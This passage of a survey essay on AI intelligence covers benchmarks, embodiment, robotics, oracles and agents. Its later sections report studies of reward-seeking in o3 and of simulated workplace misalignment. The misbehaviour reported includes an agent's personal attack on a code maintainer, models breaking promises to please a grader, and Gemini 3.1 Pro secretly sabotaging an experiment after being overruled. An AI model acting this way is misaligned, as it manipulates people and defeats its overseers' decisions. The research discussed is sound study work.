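Suppose every day is either sunny or wet, and two forecasters have to predict the third day's weather from the first two. One always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and the other always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences of three days, and each forecaster is right about four of them, as any other rule would be.

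Realists reply that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, and almost all long sequences have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of ones and zeros can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The real world is much more orderly. Similar causes usually have similar effects, and in many places a sunny day makes another sunny day more likely. A learner that expects such regularities will beat one that doesn't in almost every situation people care about. Legg and Hutter's measure takes this into account by giving more weight to simpler environments.

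This reply makes the theorem much less relevant, because nobody needs a machine that can cope with a universe of random noise. But it doesn't prove that one learner is best for the orderly world we live in. Deserts and forests are both orderly, but a method that saves effort by assuming open ground will do badly in a forest. A more flexible method could learn which kind of place it was in, but that would take time and computing power.

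### What AI benchmark scores have in common

Researchers can look for something like *g* in AI by treating language models as the people taking the tests and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that was even stronger than the human one, though they thought this might be partly because the benchmarks were so alike. Krakauer, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) have since found a strong first factor in newer data:

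| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The methods vary, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu's 96 also include some models more than once, with different reasoning settings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a more varied collection, including tests of vision and computer use, and found that the first factor explained only about half the variation.

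Some of the factor's strength comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction using a measure that counts only the variation benchmarks share, and the figure fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although there was too little data to rule out no change. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an older set of scores appeared to be a proxy for model size.

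The first factor doesn't explain all the differences between models' scores. Zhu predicted models' scores on benchmarks of economically useful work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, but this small improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. Epoch AI found a weak second factor that it named "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on this factor were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

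Krakauer argues that the general factor hides specialised abilities, partly because most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once it is removed. But the negative correlations are largely a result of arithmetic. If five tests depend about equally on the general factor, the remainders after removing it must cancel out, so their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. Two difficult tests of mathematics and science still had a correlation of 0.59 after the removal, which is more informative, though with only 19 models this could easily change.

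A strong first factor means that one number can summarise how these models compare, but it doesn't explain why. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance at all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

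Nor can a shared factor reveal a weakness that all the models have. Consider three imaginary models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Planning | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all the variation, yet every model is far worse at planning than at language. Real models show a similar pattern to some extent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had similar profiles. Language and general knowledge were among their strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among their weakest. AI systems can therefore share a strong general factor and still be strange intelligences by human standards.

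### Better at everything without a single scale

A realist can concede that no scale ranks all minds and still expect a superintelligence. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete, however many points each event is worth. The weighting affects who wins only if each athlete wins some events. Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, which we could check one domain at a time. Such a system might consist of separate programs, each with its own speciality.

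Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over AI systems as long as those systems have a different architecture from ours. This is a reasonable guess, but their account of intelligence doesn't imply it, since a mind with a different design could still surpass ours at every task. And as Dung argues, an AI system might overpower us without being better at everything.

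Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists tend to worry about superintelligence, while pluralists worry more about specific harms such as biased decisions in criminal justice. The decathlon example suggests that pluralists have no reason to ignore superintelligence, but they can doubt that the word "intelligent" would help them predict its behaviour.

If intelligence were one quantity and AIXI were its perfect form, every increase in intelligence would bring a system closer to AIXI, so we could expect more intelligent systems to behave more like expected utility maximisers. If intelligence is many abilities, systems can become more intelligent in different ways. One system might become far better at predicting what will happen without its preferences becoming more consistent, while another might become better at carrying out long plans. Both would be more intelligent, but we would have to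 measure their preferences directly to find out whether either had come closer to maximising anything.

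## Whether intelligence needs a body

Intelligence tests leave out nearly every skill that involves the body, from carpentry to football. Some philosophers and roboticists regard this as a serious mistake, because thinking evolved in animals that had to move around and stay alive. Their arguments support two claims that people often merge:

- A system needs a body to be competent.
- A system needs a living body, with needs, to have goals of its own.

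A robot arm in a car factory has a body but isn't alive, so it meets the requirement for competence but not the one for goals. If the claim about competence is true, a superintelligence couldn't be just a program on a server. If only the claim about goals is true, such a program could be superintelligent, but it wouldn't be an agent in the strong sense.

### Whether bodily skills show intelligence

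In *Intelligence Socialism*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares two views of skill. Elitists think that skills such as mathematics and chess require and display intelligence in a way that carpentry and gymnastics don't. Socialists, in her sense of the word, deny this difference. Pavese takes the socialist view and finds elitism throughout psychology. The first intelligence tests covered only verbal, logical and mathematical skills, and later ones hardly widened the range. When Howard Gardner included bodily skill in his list of intelligences, many psychologists dismissed it as mere aptitude. People also tend to agree that a maths genius is a genius, but hesitate to say the same of a football genius.

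Pavese separates whether a skill aims at knowledge from whether it needs muscles. People can play chess in their heads, but they play to win, not to discover the truth. Someone adding on an abacus wants the true answer but needs fingers to get it.

She argues that if we judge intelligence by behaviour, all skilful behaviour counts as intelligent simply because it is skilful. She adds that since similar effects usually have similar causes, the mental processes behind bodily skill are probably like those behind theoretical skill. She presents this argument as a way to shift the burden of proof onto elitists.

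The step about behaviour fits Legg and Hutter's definition, because a goalkeeper who saves penalties is achieving a goal. The step about causes is weaker, since a grandmaster and a chess program can find the same move in very different ways. Even if Pavese is right about both, it doesn't follow that intelligence needs a body, because a mathematician who can't catch a ball is still intelligent.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Moravec

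Early AI programs such as the General Problem Solver worked with descriptions of the world that programmers had written for them. From 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work this way. A driving instructor may tell a beginner to change into second gear at 10 miles an hour. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, without consulting a rule. Programmers could add rules for hills and heavy traffic, but they would then need more rules for when each of these applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because their bodies and concerns make some things stand out as relevant.

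He thought the same was true of chess. Pavese quotes his story of a grandmaster whose arm, under extreme time pressure, sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test of Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own. This suggests he wasn't consciously working through rules, but it can't rule out unconscious calculation.

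In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that acted without a central model of their surroundings. One of them had three layers of control:

1. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles.
2. The middle layer made it wander, choosing a new direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The top layer picked out distant places and headed for them.

Each layer linked sensors to motors, and higher layers could influence lower ones. Another robot collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm reached out when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. No part of the program had to record that the robot had found a can. Brooks hoped to work up from insect-like behaviour to human intelligence by adding layers, but his robots never came close to that.

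Hans Moravec, another roboticist, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but has had little time to refine abstract reasoning. According to Pavese, some machine learning researchers go further and rank motor skills above chess because it is so hard to program a robot to hold an egg without breaking it. That doesn't follow, because how hard a skill is to program depends partly on the available methods and data.

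### What AI systems could do without a body by late 2026

Language models have become very good at reasoning without having a body. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A system therefore doesn't need a body of its own to reason well about abstract subjects.

Dreyfus's defenders can answer that these models learned from the writing of people who had bodies. This is true, and it leaves open whether intelligence could have arisen in a world without bodies. But once the writing exists, its origin does not obviously limit what a program can do.

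Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules has lasted better, because language models learn their methods from examples. In 1992 he argued that systems that learn this way would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. Language models can generalise well enough to prove new theorems without any of these. They also make errors that few people would make, so he may have been right that such systems would not generalise as people do.

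Movement is a harder test of the claim about competence. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting.

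The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could also walk the robot to a destination. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Using the abacus also takes precise finger movements, so the difficulty seems to be handling awkward objects rather than movement itself.

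Language models have also improved quickly at controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot tried 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

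In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the evaluation company Playground ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of any designed specially for robots. But the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, and each task it finished took about half an hour and cost about $115.

Other developers train models specifically for robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In tests on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, humanoid robots using the model picked out metal brackets and put them in the right containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The tests covered only one kind of job, and according to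 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took.

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and none could make a humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. Speed is one reason for caution about direct control. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while they waited. The models did much better when they gave general instructions to a separate program that had already learned to control the robot. With a robot arm, older models supervising this program ruined most of its performance on tasks it could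 do alone. The best newer models did much less damage, and the strongest helped the program with tasks it couldn't do alone.

This arrangement partly resembles Brooks's layers, because a fast lower level handles the movement. But the upper level is a central system that reasons about the whole situation, which Brooks wanted to do without. Samuel Greengard's article *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes Brooks as saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". The results of 2026 show that this was a poor guide to which systems would succeed, though skill with language may not be the reason they did. GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its scores for programming and general ability would predict, and Playground suspects that developers have begun training their models for robots.

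Moravec was right about the order in which machines would gain abilities, since they proved major theorems before they could load a washing machine. But the gap may not last. Playground estimates the odds that the best robot-control system at a given time would outscore a leading one from 2024. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026.

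Some physical skills also require less of a body than experts had assumed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who designed the test says he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. They learned to do both with cameras alone, but they too relied on human bodies, because they learned from demonstrations by people who operated the robots remotely.

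Loading a washing machine requires some sort of body. But Berman and colleagues connected the same language models to humanoids, four-legged robots and robot arms, with varying success. The models' competence therefore doesn't depend on one particular kind of body, although some supporters of embodied cognition would expect it to.

### Why things matter to living things

The claim about goals doesn't depend on how well robots perform. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, defended a view called enactivism, which Thompson developed further in *Mind in Life* (2007). The view draws on earlier work by Varela and Humberto Maturana on how a living cell produces itself. The cell's chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Maturana and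 Varela called this self-production autopoiesis.

A cell that stops producing itself falls apart, so its surroundings can be good or bad for it. Thompson gives the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food for the bacterium, rather than just a molecule, because the bacterium needs it to survive. Enactivists see this as the simplest case of something mattering to a creature. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but its existence doesn't depend on keeping the room at 20°C.

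The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that for things to be better or worse from a system's own point of view, the system must not only produce itself but also detect when it is getting close to collapse and act to prevent it. A system that only produced itself might last until it collapsed, without ever responding to signs of danger.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines intelligence using similar ideas. He argues that intelligence is fundamentally the ability to survive, because we formed the concept by observing living things. Sensors and motors don't make a robot embodied in his sense, since it doesn't depend on its surroundings as an organism does. He thinks that if a machine is only a tool, any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who designed or use it.

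Like some forms of pluralism, this definition makes every surviving species intelligent, and by that standard a lichen that lives for thousands of years seems to be doing better than we are. Bruiger partly accepts this awkward consequence. The argument from origins is also weak. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly, and an ability that evolved for survival can likewise come to serve other ends.

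In an earlier essay, *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), Bruiger criticises the habit of treating minds as machines. He argues that another machine can copy a machine exactly because it is a human design, but nobody designed the brain, and any description of it is a model that may leave something out. A program could match that description perfectly without matching the brain. He adds that the brain devotes most of its effort to running a body and very little to deliberate reasoning, so AI researchers who start from reasoning have chosen an unrepresentative part of the mind.

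These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could reproduce a person by simulating a brain. They count for less against AI systems that don't imitate brains, which may not need to, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because people built aeroplanes out of a creature's desire to get from one place to another. But that desire doesn't explain how aeroplanes stay up.

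### Whether a target has to matter

A guided missile follows an aircraft through its turns until it hits the aircraft or runs out of fuel. Nothing matters to the missile, but that makes it no less dangerous to the pilot. A system can therefore pursue a target effectively without having anything at stake. Bruiger himself accepts that we can describe intelligence and agency purely in terms of behaviour.

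Even bacteria can pursue things they don't need. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use. Enactivists can say that the bacterium is making a mistake, and that it can do so only because it has needs. This may be a real difference between a bacterium and a missile, but it doesn't make the bacterium's swimming any more effective.

Enactivists can also say that the target belongs to the missile's designers, not the missile. That may be the best way to use the word "goal", but it would be risky to conclude that only a living machine would resist being switched off, since Bostrom's machine for calculating pi isn't alive and would still have a reason to resist. Enactivism also doesn't settle whether training gives AI systems targets that nobody chose for them.

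Bruiger worries that engineers who want fully autonomous machines may end up making artificial organisms. Such machines would have needs that could conflict with ours, so automation meant to extend human control could cause us to lose it. The warning is sensible, but avoiding artificial organisms would not be enough to make AI safe if a system without needs can also pursue a harmful target.

### Damasio and the Iowa gambling task

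The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people can't make good decisions without bodily feelings. If he is right, the claim about competence may be partly true, at least for humans. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had frontal lobe damage from a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion and made one disastrous decision after another, losing his job and savings. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for an appointment. When Damasio finally suggested one, the man agreed at once.

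Damasio explained such cases with what he called somatic markers. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a sinking feeling in the stomach. When the person later considers a similar choice, the reaction returns and steers them away before they have worked out the consequences. He thought patients like Elliot had lost these signals.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested this with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Each player gets $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card wins some money, but some cards also bring a loss:

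| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Overall result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, continued to favour A and B.

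In 1997 the researchers measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated during the game. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat more before they drew from A or B. None of the patients did. At card 20, none of the healthy players could say what was going on. By about card 50 they all had a hunch that A and B were riskier, and by card 80 seven could explain why. The other three still chose well. Three of the patients also worked out which decks were bad, but kept drawing from them.

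Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well nearly always already knew which decks were better. The players' feelings may therefore have followed from their knowledge. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When they rearranged the cards to put heavy losses near the start, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people, so the patients' original problem may have been difficulty in changing their minds.

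Other researchers tested people whose brains receive weaker signals from the body. People with damaged spinal cords did no worse than healthy players, and neither did people whose nerves had stopped producing normal bodily reactions. Damasio had allowed for this by suggesting that the brain can bypass the body and simulate its reactions. But if a simulation is good enough, the decision doesn't depend on a real bodily reaction, and a machine might use a simulation too.

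A machine might not even need that. A program that kept a running average for each deck would find that A and B lose $25 a card while C and D gain $25, and it would switch decks without feeling anything. Damasio's patients show that a person can reason well about a decision and still be unable to make it sensibly. A machine that spent half an hour comparing appointment dates would also need something to stop it, but a time limit could do that.

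## Whether a superintelligence would have to be an agent

A machine that can reason well without a body or feelings might not need goals either. Several researchers have proposed building very capable AI that only answers questions or carries out limited tasks. Most of their critics accept that such a system is possible, but expect agents to be more useful and therefore to outcompete it.

### Drexler's system of services

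The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people should picture advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single mind. Each service does one kind of task with a limited amount of time and computing power, and stops once it has delivered the result. A translation service might need to know a great deal about the world, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it is given. Together the services could do any intellectual work that people wanted, including creating new services.

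This lets Drexler explain rapid progress without a machine that improves itself. AI development consists of many separate tasks, which services could take over one at a time. For example:

1. A service reads recent research and proposes a change to a training method.
2. Another service writes the code and trains a trial system.
3. Other services test the trial system and look for faults.
4. The developers decide whether to adopt the change. If they do, they can use the new method to improve every service, including the ones that did this work.

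Each round could be faster than the last, as in Bostrom's account of self-improvement, but no service would have to aim at keeping the process going.

People might not keep their role in development for long, though. Suppose that developing a system takes ten steps of a month each, and AI services cut nine of the steps to a day each. Development then takes about 39 days, 30 of which go to the one step that people still do. A company that automated this step too could finish in ten days. If the step is deciding what to build next, competition would push companies to hand over to AI the decisions that Drexler expected people to make.

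For large projects, Drexler suggested that some services should propose plans, others should criticise them, and people should choose among them. A service with a hidden aim could then mislead people only if its critics colluded with it. He thought developers could make this unlikely by training the critics differently and giving them no shared history.

Developers have since relied less on specialised systems than Drexler expected. By 2026 they were using the same general models for programming, research, conversation and controlling robots. A general model can still work as a service if it handles one limited request at a time. But Drexler's safeguard becomes weaker because the planner and its critics may be copies of the same system.

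### Machines that only answer questions

An older proposal is to build a superintelligence that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar that he called a tool. He compared it to Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded the same year, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, that an oracle might be safer than an AI that could act freely, but would still be dangerous. One reason is that an oracle can be an agent. If its final goal were to give correct answers, it would have reason to acquire more computers to check them and to steer people towards easier questions.

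Even its answers could be a way of acting. Suppose an oracle earns a point whenever its forecast about a struggling bank comes true:

| What the oracle announces | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | – |
| "The bank will survive" | 15% | 85% |
| "The bank will fail" | 95% | 95% |

The bank would probably have survived if the oracle had made no prediction. But customers rush to withdraw their money when they hear that the bank will fail, so an oracle that chooses its answers to earn points will predict failure and cause it.

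Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only the hidden answers count towards its score. A forecast that nobody sees can't affect the bank, so the oracle does best by predicting that the bank will survive. This removes the incentive to manipulate people through forecasts, although the oracle still has the goal of scoring well.

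In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) want to remove that goal too. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to work out the probability of an answer to a question. Language models learn to imitate what people write, but Scientist AI would treat that writing as something to explain. If a website claimed that a pill cured colds, the possible explanations would include that the pill works and that the website's owner is selling it.

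Scientist AI would use several theories rather than only the most likely one. The developers of an AI agent could therefore use it as a guardrail. Suppose the agent plans to run a chemical process. One theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that the process is harmless. Another, with a probability of 10%, implies that it has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If the developers had set a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the process, even though the most likely theory implies that it is safe.

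The right probabilities depend only on the evidence and the question, so a system that just calculated them would have no incentive to change the world to fit its forecasts. Bengio and his colleagues would also restrict the system's ability to act and to carry information from one question to the next. Their design describes what the system should calculate, but a neural network trained to approximate those calculations might learn something else that fitted the training data equally well. The system's safety would therefore depend partly on how close the approximation was.

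### Why agents might win out

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete systems without agency because agents are worth more money and can become more intelligent by choosing what to learn and what to compute.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest temperature, in whole degrees from 1 to 1,000, at which an alloy melts. Each test shows only whether a sample melts at one temperature. A system that chooses the tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs about ten tests. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 1,500 on average, because both the melting temperature and the one just below it have to be tested by chance.

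A similar advantage applies to a system's internal computation. A system that can choose which memories to look up, or which line of reasoning to continue, will waste less computing power than one that follows a fixed procedure.

This is a strong argument for letting systems make choices, but it doesn't show that they need final goals about the outside world. Scientist AI could work out which test would be most informative and leave people to run it. The main drawback is that this takes longer. A system can also choose its next calculation without having any goal beyond finding the answer.

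The commercial argument is harder to answer, because delay costs money. A company that uses AI only for advice has to pay someone to read the advice and act on it. That person may take an hour to approve a step that the system selected in a second, and often has less information about the matter than the system does. In share trading, for example, a competitor whose system acts directly will have made the trade by then.

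Other people can make a system part of an agent even if it wasn't designed to be one, as developers already do with language models. The system still only answers questions, but the program around it acts on the answers to pursue a goal. The better the system is at planning, the more capable the resulting agent will be. So even developers who succeeded in building an oracle would have to control who used it and how.

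By 2026 companies were selling the leading models as agents, and customers were using them singly or in teams. Developers were also giving them more and more permission to act without asking. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that runs a profitable shop in an office, and OpenClaw, a program that gives agents broad access to a person's tools. In one real incident, the maintainer of a volunteer project rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code.

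So the commercial prediction has largely come true, but whether great capability requires agency remains unsettled, because the same models can also answer a single question and stop.

### How researchers tested whether o3 sought reward

An agent built from a language model might have no goals of its own if users supply every aim, but training could give it some. In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward usually comes from another program, called a grader. The model might learn to do the tasks well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that.

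AI researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The game-playing systems that went round in circles to earn points were reward hacking, but they weren't seeking reward in this sense because they had no concept of a grader. A model seeks reward without hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test but decides not to because it expects the grader to catch the cheating.

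Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. It tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that was meant to increase o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

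The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. Each set of documents described a conflict between two of four parties: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while the users prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared the code the two copies wrote.

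The researchers described a conflict between what the grader liked and what users liked, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them. They used training documents rather than instructions because a model could have disbelieved the instructions or recognised them as a test.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The increase was clear on some sets but small or uncertain on others. The side o3 took in conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

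Højmark and his colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The figures show how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
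| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

They also checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, though it often failed to distinguish the user-pleasing model from one that favoured the grader. Redwood Research had separately trained a copy of the same open model in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. In one test of coding style, this copy shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of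 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The results for o3 are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader wants. But they come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might not have changed the model's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour.

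### When varied training favours reward-seeking

The variety of tasks in training may explain such differences. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

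Suppose that training consists of 10,000 attempts, and compare a trick that works on only one kind of task with the habit of working out what the grader wants:

| Kinds of task in training | Attempts in which the trick can help | Attempts in which the habit can help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Training can strengthen a trait only when the AI uses it, so more varied training reinforces each specialised trick less often. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier, simpler model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

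The argument applies to any strategy that helps with many tasks, including arithmetic and checking one's work. Which strategies a model learns also depends on what the graders reward. OpenAI added a small amount of training in beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on varied tasks makes general habits more likely, but developers still have some influence over which ones.

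### Why seeking reward is not the same as maximising one utility function

A system that sought as much reward as possible in every situation, for the whole of its future, would have a single fixed utility function. Hutter's AIXI is such an agent, but nobody has shown that o3 or any other language model is one.

Højmark and his colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. A model might think about graders when it sees a programming test, because its training included many such tests, but in an ordinary conversation it might follow its sense of what users like. A utility function could cover both cases, but as Shah's objection implies, a function that only recorded what the model did in each situation would not predict what it would do in a new one.

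A model's time horizon also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the usual kind of reward-seeker as one that seeks a high reward only on the current episode, the attempt about to be graded. It would not give up 1 point now to gain 10 points on later tasks, whereas an agent that maximised its total reward would. It would also have little reason to preserve itself beyond the current task, so the argument about convergent instrumental goals applies to it less strongly. If no grader is present, it isn't clear what such a model would seek.

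A model might instead seek reward as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its goals. Højmark's experiment can't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake, because the model would try to please the grader in both cases. When researchers first saw o3's written reasoning, many concluded that it only wanted reward on the current episode. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The difference could matter later, because a model that wanted reward only as a means would stop pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about.

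Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores. This suggests that the models tend towards one kind of goal, which is much weaker than having a stable ranking of all outcomes.

### What models did in simulated workplaces

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and his colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested models from six developers for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions. Only agentic misalignment involves agency in the strong sense.

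In one simulation, a model played a research assistant at an AI company. The assistant had objected that an experiment might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers had overruled it. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run. The other ten models never hid theirs, but each interfered openly in at least two runs.

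Lynch and colleagues caution against reading these figures as rates for real workplaces, because they searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The motive came partly from the simulation, which included a record of the assistant's earlier objections. The model may have been continuing the role it had been given, but the same could happen at a real company whose records gave its AI system a similar role.

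In another simulation, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to help close down his business and conceal a payment to himself. The model behaved very differently from run to run:

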